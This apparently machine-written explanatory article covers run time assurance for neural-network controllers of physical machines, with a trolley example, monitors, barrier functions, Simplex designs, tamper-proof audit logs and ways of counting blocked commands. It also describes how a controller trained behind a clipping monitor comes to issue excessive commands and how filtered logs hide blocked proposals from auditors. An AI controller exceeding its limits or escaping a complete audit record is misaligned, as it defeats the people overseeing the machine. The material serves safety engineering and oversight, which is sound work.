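# Independent audit logs and enforced operating limits for AI controllers of physical machines

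## A learned controller, its monitor and its audit server

A learned controller is a control program that acquired its behaviour through training rather than from hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of sums and multiplications whose coefficients training has adjusted until the output serves the task. Engineers use such networks to fly drones, drive cars and keep walking robots upright. A network may do these tasks very well even though its builders cannot predict what it will do in every situation.

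A common approach is to leave the learned controller unchanged and put a much simpler device, the monitor, between it and the motor. The monitor compares each command with limits that people set beforehand and intervenes when a command would break one. A separate computer, the audit server, receives a record of what happened and stores it where neither the controller nor the monitor can rewrite it.

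### The parts

In this example, a neural network is the learned controller, and it drives a trolley back and forth on a straight rail 20 m long. The trolley is the mechanism, the physical machine that the controller drives. Sensors measure the trolley's position and speed. The controller reads these measurements and issues a new speed command 20 times a second. An actuator, here an electric motor with a brake, turns the commands into force.

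The trolley may go no faster than 2 m/s and has to stay between 0 and 20 m. These are its operating limits, which are boundaries that people set in advance on commands or physical quantities. It brakes at 2 m/s², so from top speed it stops in one second, over 1 m of rail. The motor or brake responds 0.1 s after a measurement, and at top speed the trolley covers another 0.2 m in that time, so it needs 1.2 m in total to stop.

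The monitor checks commands and measurements against the limits and can act on the result. Engineers call this kind of protection run time assurance. The definition in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, "not simply an alarm".

The backup controller takes over when the monitor withdraws control from the learned one. It has to be simple enough to trust, and it can be far less capable than the network it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. The trolley's backup controller only brakes to a standstill. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller might fly a safe holding circle, an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021).

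The audit server takes no part in driving the trolley. If the server fails, the trolley can keep moving exactly as before, and the failure affects only the evidence.

Other writers use other names for most of these parts. The table lists the terms used here beside those in Hobbs's tutorial and in a standard for unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe that standard in *ASTM F3269*.

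| Part | On the trolley | Tutorial's term | Aviation standard's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The trolley on its rail | Plant | Larger system |
| Learned controller | Neural network | Primary controller | Complex function |
| Monitor | Checks each speed command | Monitor and decision logic | Safety monitor and switch |
| Backup controller | Brakes to a standstill | Backup controller | Recovery function |
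| Proposed command | What the network puts out | Desired input | Complex function output |
| Applied command | What the motor finally receives | Actual input | RTA output |
| Audit server | Keeps the log | (none) | (none) |

### Why the limits sit outside the network

It would be simpler to prove, before the trolley moves, that its network will never send it off the rail. Testing cannot prove this. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 110,000 years of continuous flying. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers whole ranges of inputs at once.

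Such proofs remain hard to get for neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the yearly contest between the tools that attempt them. They still call the task an open problem and write that deep-learning systems now in use largely lack formal guarantees. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists two obstacles: the methods scale poorly to large networks, and they can express only some of the properties an engineer might want to prove.

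Verifying a network becomes harder still when it drives a mechanism, because each command changes the state from which the network computes the next one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard cases of a network controlling a simulated machine. In four cases the controller does not meet its specification. Of the other eight, their new tool certified six, and no other tool certified either of the remaining two, a four-rotor drone and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

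Akinwande and colleagues' hardest test resembles the trolley, except that the network works from images. A car approaches a stopped obstacle, the state consists of a distance and a speed, and the network issues a braking command 20 times a second. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, which leaves 2,752, or more than a quarter of all cells. An undecided cell is a range of distances and speeds for which nobody has shown either that the car always stops in time or that it sometimes fails to, so it is not necessarily dangerous. Even the settled results may not hold with the real camera, because the analysis replaced it with a second network that generates the images.

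A trolley whose network reads position and speed directly is an easier case, and a proof may well be possible. The same tools took at most a few seconds on a pendulum with two state variables. But such a proof holds for only one particular network, so it has to be redone if the owner retrains the network.

The main argument for a monitor, made by Hobbs and colleagues, is that checking the protective part gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the check when the controller changes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, argue that the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run, should be made for the gate in front of the actuator rather than for whatever generates the commands. One of their conditions is that the learned controller has no other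 channel to the actuator, which is easy to violate in a real installation. For example, a maintenance cable that lets the controller send commands directly to the motor would invalidate the argument.

The quality of the network still matters when there is a monitor, because a trolley that the monitor brakes on every run is safe but nearly useless. Hobbs and her colleagues present run time assurance as a way to add confidence, and say that it cannot replace having some confidence in the controller itself.

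Some ordinary cars also use this arrangement. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses Nvidia's Drive AV software, which runs an end-to-end AI system for the core driving and a classical safety system in parallel.

### One control cycle

Suppose the sensors report the trolley at 18.75 m, heading for the 20 m end at 2 m/s. The learned controller takes both numbers and proposes a command to hold 2 m/s. So far the trolley is within all its limits, and the command is within the speed limit.

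The monitor then calculates where the trolley would stop if this command went through and full braking began one cycle later. In the 0.05 s before the next cycle, the trolley would travel 0.1 m, to 18.85 m, and it would need another 1.2 m to stop. It would come to rest at 20.05 m, 5 cm past the end of the rail.

So the monitor blocks the proposed command and hands control to the backup controller. The applied command, the one the actuator receives, is full braking, and the trolley stops at 19.95 m. If the network had proposed the same 2 m/s at 18.65 m, the monitor's sum would have been 19.95 m, and the monitor would have passed the command to the motor unchanged.

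Five centimetres is a small margin, and a real monitor would allow for measurement errors. Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes a warehouse robot for which the same calculation includes a fixed margin of 0.2 m. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 0.95 m of clear space. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 m of the aisle is reliably clear, the monitor must refuse the command, even if it looks like a sensible way to reach the pallet.

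The cycle ends with a log entry that records the time, the measured position and speed, the proposed command, the relevant limit, the monitor's verdict and the applied command. A copy goes to the audit server. The record that Or suggests for each decision is similar, but adds the observations behind the command and the evidence behind the verdict. The log needs both the proposed and the applied command. If it held only applied commands, it would show a trolley braking in good time before the end of its rail, but not that the network had proposed a command that would have carried it off.

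Then the next cycle begins. The system runs 72,000 cycles an hour, and if the network is competent, the monitor passes nearly every command unchanged.

### Enforcing, recording and auditing

The cycle includes enforcing and recording, and auditing comes later. Enforcing changes what the actuator does, and it has to happen before the command takes effect. Recording keeps evidence of what happened. In auditing, someone other than the operator compares evidence with the limits. A system can have any one of these without the others, though people often speak of "oversight" as if they came together.

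An elevator interlock keeps the doors shut while the car is moving and keeps the car still while the doors are open. A plain mechanical interlock enforces these limits without recording anything, so if a passenger pulls at the doors ten times between floors, nobody can tell afterwards. Designers who want a record have to specify one. The F-16 fighter, for example, has an automatic system designed to keep it from flying into the ground. In May 2016, the system pulled a jet out of a dive after its student pilot had passed out. In the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, recording every activation is a separate item from the requirements for preventing collisions.

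A Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows that recording alone neither prevents harm nor ensures accurate reporting. In October 2023 the car hit a woman and stopped, failed to detect that she was trapped underneath, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her more than 20 feet. Nothing in the car blocked the manoeuvre. Its records showed the dragging, as NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, recounts, but Cruise left it out of the crash report it had to file with the federal road safety regulator. Cruise was criminally charged and fined $500,000.

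Auditing alone is unusual because an auditor needs a record to examine. The school district in Austin, Texas, made its own, using bus cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop sign is out. When district police reviewed the footage, they found Waymo's driverless taxis doing this. An assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district had no monitor in the cars and did not rely on the cars' own logs. Its findings still had consequences. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. But reviewing footage cannot stop a car from passing a bus, and Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued after the recall and put the district's count at 23.

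The Austin method works because cars pass school buses in public, but a blocked command is visible only in the log. When the trolley's monitor turns "hold 2 m/s" into full braking, a camera beside the rail shows the trolley stopping but not the command that the network proposed. An outsider who wants to read the log usually has to ask the company that holds it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes investigators who examine AI systems after incidents without full inside access as often dependent on the provider's voluntary cooperation. An audit server avoids that dependence if it receives each entry as it arises and the operator does not control it.

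Enforced operating limits grew out of protective control systems of the 1990s, such as the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan and colleagues trace that line to the first edition of the aviation standard in 2017. The model for audit logs was the aircraft flight recorder. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots should carry an equivalent, arguing that without one nobody could establish how and why a robot had caused an accident. *Embodied AI* (2025) was still calling on standards bodies to make such recorders compulsory.

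## Operating limits and how a separate monitor enforces them

The command that the monitor blocked at 18.75 m broke none of the trolley's written limits on speed and position. The monitor has to enforce a stricter boundary that follows from those limits.

### Command limits, state limits and the recoverable set

A command limit restricts the commands the controller may issue. On the trolley, no speed command may exceed 2 m/s in either direction. A monitor can check this without any sensor because it only has to compare the command with a fixed number.

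A state limit applies to the mechanism itself. For example, the trolley's measured position must stay between 0 and 20 m. Command limits cannot replace state limits, since a mechanism does not always follow its commands. On a sloping rail, the trolley might roll at 2.3 m/s when commanded to move at 1.5 m/s.

If the monitor checks only speed, the network can propose 2 m/s in every cycle, and the trolley will hit the end of the rail at 2 m/s with every command approved. Adding a simple position check hardly helps. At 19.9 m, speed and position are both still within their limits, and if the monitor brakes only when the trolley reaches 20 m, there is not enough rail left for the 1.2 m it needs to stop.

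Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it breaks no limit, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the mechanism in the recoverable set, the smaller set of states from which the backup controller can still keep it within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues call this the safe set.

For the trolley, it follows from school mechanics. Let x be the position in metres and v the speed towards the 20 m end. In the 0.1 s before the brake responds, the trolley keeps its speed and covers 0.1v. Braking at 2 m/s² then takes v²/(2 × 2), or v²/4. The trolley can stop on the rail as long as

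x + 0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 20.

The latest point to start braking is where the two sides are equal. At 2 m/s the trolley needs 1.2 m to stop, so that point is 18.8 m. At 1 m/s it needs only 0.35 m, so braking can start as late as 19.65 m. A monitor that always braked at 18.8 m would also be safe, but it would needlessly keep a slow trolley away from the last metre of rail.

The monitor acted at 18.75 m, slightly before the latest possible point, because the trolley would have left the recoverable set by the monitor's next check.

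The set depends on the brake as well as the rail. If wear halves the braking to 1 m/s², the trolley needs 2.2 m to stop from full speed, so the monitor has to trigger the brake at 17.8 m. A monitor that still assumes 2 m/s² would wait until 18.8 m, and the trolley would hit the end at about 1.4 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid once the real system deviates significantly from its model. They propose including a range of disturbances in the model and requiring safety for every value in that range. For the trolley, this means using the worst braking that the maintenance rules tolerate. The calculation also needs accurate position and speed readings, so a corrupted sensor, or one that the monitor shares with the network, can make it fail.

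Few machines have a recoverable set that can be written as a one-line formula. For an aircraft with many state variables, finding any formula in advance may be intractable. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller's manoeuvre at run time and check that the path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the machine can remain indefinitely, such as a standstill or a safe holding circle. This needs computing power in every cycle, and the longer the manoeuvre, the more an error in the model or the measurements distorts the forecast. Hobbs and colleagues also note that a simulation tests only separate points along the path, so it does not strictly prove that the machine stays within its limits between them.

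### Rejecting, clipping, switching and correcting

When the monitor finds a command unacceptable, it has to put something in its place. The simplest monitor just rejects the command and forwards only those that pass the check. This takes almost no work to build, but the motor still has to do something in that cycle. If it carries on with the last command it accepted, rejection protects the machine only where carrying on is safe. Rejecting a request for 3 m/s in the middle of the rail leaves the trolley at a harmless 2 m/s. But if the monitor rejects "hold 2 m/s" at 18.75 m, the trolley continues at 2 m/s anyway and crashes as it would have without a monitor.

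Clipping replaces a command that is too large with the nearest permitted one. For a speed command u, the trolley's monitor would compute

applied command = max(−2, min(2, u)),

which turns 3 m/s into 2 m/s and leaves 1.5 m/s alone. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth versions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that avoid the sudden corner at the limit. The price is that a smooth version alters permitted commands too. With limits of −1 and 1, a permitted command of 1 comes out as 0.76. Clipping to a fixed range has the same weakness as the check on speed alone, because it takes no account of where the trolley is. A network that trains behind a clipping monitor may also come to rely on it.

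The third method is to switch to the backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture. In each cycle, the monitor predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed command. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the proposed command through. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command instead. The trolley starts inside the recoverable set, and any command that passes the check keeps it there. The backup controller also keeps it there, because the set consists of the states that the backup can handle. The trolley therefore never leaves the set, whatever command the network proposes.

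This approach relies heavily on the backup controller, which somebody has to design and verify beforehand. Switching is also abrupt, and a car that intervenes only by braking at full force is unpleasant to ride in. Designers must also decide when the monitor should hand control back. One cycle of full braking takes 0.1 m/s off the trolley's speed, which can be enough to bring it back into the recoverable set. If the monitor returns control at once, the network proposes 2 m/s again, and the brake may switch on and off all the way to the end of the rail. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators. A latched monitor avoids it by keeping the backup in charge until a separate condition holds. The F-16's ground-collision system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems wait for a person to reset them, which would leave the trolley stopped at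 19.95 m until someone came.

A control barrier function avoids the jolt by intervening earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the trolley, a suitable choice is the distance to spare:

h = 20 − x − 0.1v − v²/4.

The monitor limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h shrinks:

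dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set, h may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross it. In the general notation, x stands for the whole state, u for the command, and the machine obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition then reads

∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

If the proposed command satisfies the condition, the monitor passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor applies the closest command that does satisfy the condition, which is the one with the smallest ‖u − u_proposed‖².

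On the trolley, u is the acceleration a that the speed command calls for. With α(h) = kh, where k is a constant that the engineer chooses, the condition becomes

a ≤ (kh − v)/(0.1 + v/2).

With k = 1 per second, the monitor lets a trolley moving at 2 m/s keep its speed until 16.8 m, where h = 2, and then slows it gently. With k = 5, the slowing starts at 18.4 m and is much harder. With k = 1, the trolley takes nearly four seconds to get from 16.8 m to within 5 cm of the end, while one that holds its speed and brakes at the last moment takes less than two.

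The difficult part is finding h, which has to include the stopping distance, so somebody must first work out the recoverable set, or a safe part of it. The remaining distance alone, 20 − x, is not enough because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration command. If the current speed violates the condition, no command can satisfy it at that instant. The method also needs derivatives of the model and, on anything more complicated than a trolley, has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cycles in which the solver finds no solution.

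An engineer can make any of these methods safer by widening the margins, but operators may not accept the result. The designers of the F-16 system put doing no harm first, not interfering with pilots second, and preventing collisions third. Researchers tested what pilots would regard as interference by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. These flights led to the rule that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

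### The architecture in the aviation standard

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (current edition 2021), sets out the switching design as a list of parts with assigned duties. One part, the "complex function", may be any software or hardware that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, such as a neural network or a bought-in automotive component without source code. A human can also fill this role.

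The parts around the complex function do have to go through an assurance process, at a level that depends on a safety assessment. The input manager accepts trusted and untrusted data, validates them, checks them for consistency and passes on only data that the other parts may rely on. One of the checks compares independent measurements using known laws of behaviour. On the trolley, a position reading that jumps 3 m in one cycle is inconsistent with a speed reading of 2 m/s.

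The safety monitor evaluates the behaviour of the complex function, the aircraft, or both. The predefined bounds are the limits that the aircraft must stay within, like the trolley's 20 m. The trigger threshold is the earlier boundary at which the monitor acts, which for the trolley is the curve x + 0.1v + v²/4 = 20. Designers set both in advance, although either may vary with the situation. The threshold has to allow for delay, which the 2017 edition divided into the time needed to read the sensors, reach a decision, and start the recovery. The trolley's 0.1 s is the sum of such delays.

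The monitor controls which source of commands the switch connects to the aircraft. A recovery function supplies the alternative commands, and an aircraft may have several such functions. A drone might have one to avoid terrain and another to avoid forbidden airspace. The 2017 edition advised designers to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable. It also suggested that repeated recoveries on one mission may indicate that the complex function is performing improperly.

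Under the standard's notion of coverage, such a system protects against a danger only if the monitor can detect it and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the trolley's owner adds a sensor that detects people on the rail from 0.5 m away. The monitor can now detect them, but the brake needs 1.2 m to stop the trolley at full speed, so the system still offers no protection when the trolley is moving fast.

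Any violation of a predefined bound counts, by definition, as a failure of the run-time assurance system. If the trolley runs off the rail, that is the system's failure however bad the network's command was, because the parts around the network were there to keep the trolley on the rail.

### Proving that the switch works

Those surrounding parts may be wrong too. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and note that a second monitor for the first would need a third. The solution is to make the switching logic simple enough to prove correct. Slagel, White and colleagues carried out such a proof at NASA in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They used a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows its rules of logic.

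Slagel and colleagues proved a general rule for the switching design. To show that a particular system is always safe, an engineer has to establish three facts. First, the system starts in a safe state. Second, the system stays safe while the untrusted controller runs until the next check, and if that check fails, the system is in a state that the backup can handle. Third, the backup, starting from any such state, keeps the system safe for as long as it runs. They also proved a version in which control returns to the untrusted controller.

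The rule treats the untrusted controller as a black box, but it still depends on some facts about the machine. In an example with one drone following another, the proof assumes that both drones stay between known minimum and maximum speeds.

The proof also depends on how often the monitor checks the system. In the drone example, it holds only if the time between checks is no longer than the difference between the highest and lowest speeds, divided by the braking rate. With the trolley's figures, that limit is one second, and the trolley's monitor checks every 0.05 s. A slower monitor would also need a wider margin, since at one check per second the trolley travels 2 m between checks.

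Another of their examples is an aircraft that cannot stop and has to stay inside a circular airspace. An untrusted controller flies it in an inner circle. When the aircraft crosses into the surrounding ring, the backup turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks plus twice its largest turning radius. With a speed of up to 20 m/s along each axis and one check per second, the aircraft can travel 28 m between checks.

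These proofs are about mathematical models of drones and do not show that the software on board matches the model. Slagel and colleagues also do not address the difficulties of industrial deployment. The gap between model and software is small for the trolley, because the model has two variables and the check is one inequality. It grows with the complexity of the backup controller.

### Using a backup that nobody has verified

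For some machines, a trustworthy backup controller is very hard to build. Fifteen aircraft flying towards the same point, for example, cannot simply brake, and a controller good enough to steer them all to safety may itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to use such a backup without verifying it first.

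The monitor always holds a complete escape plan that it has already checked. In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds further commands that should lead to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, the new sequence replaces the stored plan. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan. Then the first command of the stored plan goes to the machine.

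The learned controller's command reaches the machine only with a recovery plan that the monitor has accepted. If the backup controller produces an unusable plan, the machine follows the last accepted one. The proof of safety requires an initial safe plan, a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one, and an accurate model of the machine, but no assumptions about either controller. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

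In a simulated test of the design, seven robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units, each heading for the opposite side. At the eleventh step, the backup proposed paths that crossed. The monitor rejected them, and the robots safely followed the stored plan instead. In a second simulation with 12 robots, the monitor rejected new plans ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets. The closest two came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

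The other tests used simulated F-16 aircraft and an existing collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which its developers had compressed from a huge lookup table into neural networks. The system was designed for two aircraft. The label "networks alone" in the table means that the aircraft followed these networks directly. The black-box design required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, black-box Simplex |
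|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the case with four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours. The black-box monitor let them fly almost straight and intervened only as much as needed to maintain the required separation.

A half-foot margin between fighter jets is meaningful only if the simulation is exact, as it was in these runs because the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that produced them. Mehmood and colleagues tested the monitor's calculations with sensor errors and disturbances only for the seven robots, where the calculations took about two milliseconds. For the aircraft, a laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. That is fast enough to simulate roughly seven seconds of flight by 15 aircraft in each two-second decision period,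 so looking further ahead would need faster code or more processors. A monitor that runs out of time remains safe, but it falls back on old plans and overrides the learned controller more often.

The trolley would gain nothing from this design, because its backup is a brake, which can be verified with one line of algebra. The black-box version is worth the computation it requires when the safe manoeuvre is itself a difficult problem.

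### Acting between two checks

The monitors described so far act only at regular checks, so their margins must cover the time in between. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can act at any moment. The paper expresses the safety requirement as a hybrid automaton, a model with a few modes, such as "accelerate" and "cruise", that each have their own equations of motion and conditions for staying in the mode. From the current state, the monitor calculates when the machine will violate one of these conditions. It can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one of its own.

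Their example is a car with a faulty cruise control that must stay more than 10 m behind the car in front. The controller issues one command per second. Left alone, it eventually breaks the limit. These are the monitor's interventions in a 15-second run:

| Time | Distance | Controller's command | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 99 m | Accelerate | Holds the command back until 1.29 s |
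| 5.22 s | 100 m | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79 m | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

The monitor took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average. The same idea would let the trolley's monitor schedule the brake for when the trolley reaches 18.8 m, instead of braking at the last check before then.

The example also shows how much depends on how people write the requirement. At 9 seconds the car was doing 19.4 m/s. By the formula that Sarwar and colleagues use to relate safe speed to distance, a car 79 m behind could do nearly 25 m/s and still keep its 10 m gap, even if it braked at only 3 m/s². The monitor suppressed the command because the automaton forbids acceleration when the gap is below 100 m. That rule is much cruder than the limit it is meant to enforce, and a driver would probably find this intervention a nuisance.

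According to Sarwar and colleagues, a requirement is enforceable exactly when every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. Rail limits alone fail this test, because a trolley at 19.9 m moving at 2 m/s is still on the rail, but no action can keep it there. The recoverable set passes because braking is always available inside it. The method works only for classes of automata for which a computer can check this condition, and it has not yet been tested on physical hardware.

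### A second neural network as the monitor

All these monitors check commands by explicit rules or by simulation. Kenneth Abeloe's series of patents for Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries includes a version in which a second neural network evaluates the output of the first. The series runs from *Self-correcting controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks* (2019) to *Controller Systems and Methods of Limiting the Operation of Neural Networks* (2020).

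The first network receives the sensor data and produces an output. The second checks whether this output breaches a condition that nobody can change after installation. If it does not, the output goes to the machine. Otherwise, the controller grades the severity of the breach and then withholds the output, shuts the first network down or retrains it. For a breach that could harm the machine or someone near it, Abeloe provides for an immediate shutdown or a notice telling the user to operate the machine manually. A backup copy of the first network can run the machine during retraining.

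The second network, which checks the first, is "prevented from being retrained". In an earlier Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries patent in the series, *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, the checking part can sit on a chip that only the manufacturer may alter, while the first network keeps learning on the machine. The examples include a command to heat an oven above its recommended temperature, a command for a driverless car to change lanes after a proximity warning, and forbidden words produced by a speech generator.

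Freezing the monitoring network keeps it from drifting along with the network it supervises and makes it harder to tamper with. A formal proof about it would also stay valid. But if it evaluates a certain kind of output incorrectly on the first day, it will keep doing so for as long as the machine runs, and the patents give no reason to think that such errors are rare.

Whether a monitor should use a neural network to check a condition depends on the condition. The trolley's condition is an inequality with two measured quantities. A few lines of ordinary code evaluate it correctly every time, and a network trained to imitate them could do no better. The same is true of the oven's condition. Forbidden speech is harder to check, because a list of words misses most of what people would want to forbid and nobody can write the full condition as a formula. A trained network may be the best check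 available for speech, but it brings back the unpredictability the monitor was meant to contain. Under the aviation standard, a network that has not passed an assurance process would count as a complex function and would need its own monitor.

In its patents, Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries also describes a checker built from ordinary program logic instead of a neural network, and contrasts this "deductive mechanism" with one "inference mechanism controlling another". The deductive version is clearly better for physical limits. Where a network's skill is useful, the black-box Simplex design uses it more safely, by having the network propose escape plans and checking them in simulation.

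Retraining the network in response to a breach changes the controller in the field, so earlier tests no longer describe the network in use. In Abeloe's design, a newly trained network takes over only after its outputs have stayed within the condition for a set number of different inputs. This check catches gross errors, but a few hundred clean outputs are weak evidence against a fault that appears once in a million cycles. The fixed limits therefore have to protect the machine regardless of what retraining does.

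In some versions described in the patents, a filter saves only the pairs of inputs and outputs that stayed within the condition. This suits retraining, because the network then learns only from acceptable behaviour, but it makes the store useless as an audit record. If the monitor blocked 40 of the trolley's 72,000 commands in an hour, the store would hold the other 71,960, and the network would appear never to have proposed an unacceptable command. If the entries carried cycle numbers, an auditor would notice 40 gaps but could not tell what the network had proposed in them, or whether a failing disk had caused them. A machine that retrains itself in this way therefore needs two stores, a filtered one for training and a complete one on the audit server.

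## What counts as an attempt to exceed a limit

If the trolley's monitor blocks 40 commands in an hour, the log records 40 interventions. That number does not measure how often the network proposed a dangerous command, because a monitor can block harmless commands and let dangerous ones through.

### Attempts, interventions and exceedances

An attempt is a proposed command that, if it reached the actuator, would break a limit or make breaking it unavoidable. An intervention is an action by the monitor that changes, blocks or replaces a proposed command. An exceedance occurs when the mechanism itself passes a limit. "Attempt" does not imply intention here, because a badly trained network issues such commands whether or not it has anything like a goal.

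*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) defines a safe command, the opposite of an attempt to exceed a limit, for the certification of military aircraft. A command is safe if a vehicle that carries it out correctly stays within its limits then and at all later times under the same control system. Because the definition includes later times, a command such as holding 2 m/s at 18.75 m counts as unsafe, even though it does no harm until the trolley reaches the end of the rail.

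In symbols, let R be the recoverable set, s the current state, and F(s, u) the state at the next check if the actuator receives command u. Then u is an attempt if it breaks a command limit, or if

s ∈ R and F(s, u) ∉ R.

The condition s ∈ R is needed because outside the recoverable set even the best command ends in an exceedance. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers on a system much like the trolley, a point on a line with limited acceleration that has to stay within one unit of the centre. The point started at random positions and speeds, always inside the limit, but in 350 of 4,096 starts no controller could have kept it there. It would be wrong to log full braking from such a start as an attempt. A log can still record whether the command made the coming excess larger or smaller. The paper's own controller aims for the smallest excess in these cases.

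On the trolley, each of the three events can happen without the other two:

| Event | Attempt | Intervention | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network proposes to hold 2 m/s at 18.75 m, and the monitor brakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but the brake jams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With the monitor off for maintenance, the network proposes 3 m/s for one cycle while moving at 1.5 m/s in mid-rail | Yes | No | No |
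| The monitor's sensor reads 1 m too far, and the monitor brakes at a true 17.75 m | No | Yes | No |
| A forklift knocks the parked trolley from 19.9 m to 20.1 m | No | No | Yes |

In the third case, a motor that accelerates the trolley at 2 m/s² adds only 0.1 m/s in one cycle, so the trolley never reaches its speed limit.

### False interventions and missed attempts

A monitor makes a false intervention when it changes a command that was not an attempt to exceed a limit, and it misses an attempt when it lets one through. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect monitor as one that makes neither error. Such a monitor changes a command exactly when it would take the machine out of the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the machine safe. The number of interventions would then equal the number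 of attempts.

For the trolley, that largest set is the recoverable set, because nothing stops the trolley faster than full braking. For an aircraft with a simple backup controller, the recoverable set can be smaller, because a better pilot might recover from states that the backup cannot handle. Some commands therefore count as attempts to exceed the limit only because the backup is weak.

Real monitors can change many harmless commands. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained networks to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target. One group trained without a monitor but with a penalty for each violation. When these networks flew in two dimensions without a monitor, they broke a limit on about one step per run. A switching monitor intervened about once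 per run on networks of this kind, while one based on barrier functions intervened 135 times. Nearly all of the latter's interventions must have changed harmless commands. Barrier functions are meant to act early, but this makes their interventions nearly useless as a count of attempts.

Oh and colleagues' experiments show the opposite error. They trained simulated cars with two kinds of monitor. One simulated an escape manoeuvre before accepting each command, and the cars never broke a limit in training. The other used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, and it failed to prevent some violations.

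An intervention can increase the predicted violation of a limit. In *Who Earns the Safety?*, Wang (2026) simulated heating controllers whose limits were a band of comfortable temperatures. A barrier filter could change each command, as could an outer guard that kept commands close to those in past operating data. Wang compared a model's predicted violation for each proposed command with its prediction for the command applied. The average fell from 0.736 to 0.302 for a simple rule-based controller but rose for all six learned controllers, in one case from 0.043 to 0.305. The outer guard is the likely cause, because it enforced a different rule from the comfort band. A log therefore needs to record which limit led to each intervention.

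### Hard cases

Suppose the network was trained behind a monitor that clipped every speed command to 2 m/s. A command of 2.2 m/s then had the same effect as a command of 2 m/s, so training did not favour the lower number. On the rail, the network may send 110% of the limit whenever the task requires full speed. Each of these commands is an attempt because it exceeds the command limit, and excluding them would require guessing why the network sent them. It is better to count them and record their size, so that a constant excess of 10% is easy to recognise.

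A penalty in training can remove most such habits. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, networks trained with a switching monitor but no penalty triggered an average of 242 interventions per run, in runs of about 349 steps. Adding a small penalty for each intervention reduced the average to 1.1, in runs of about 710 steps.

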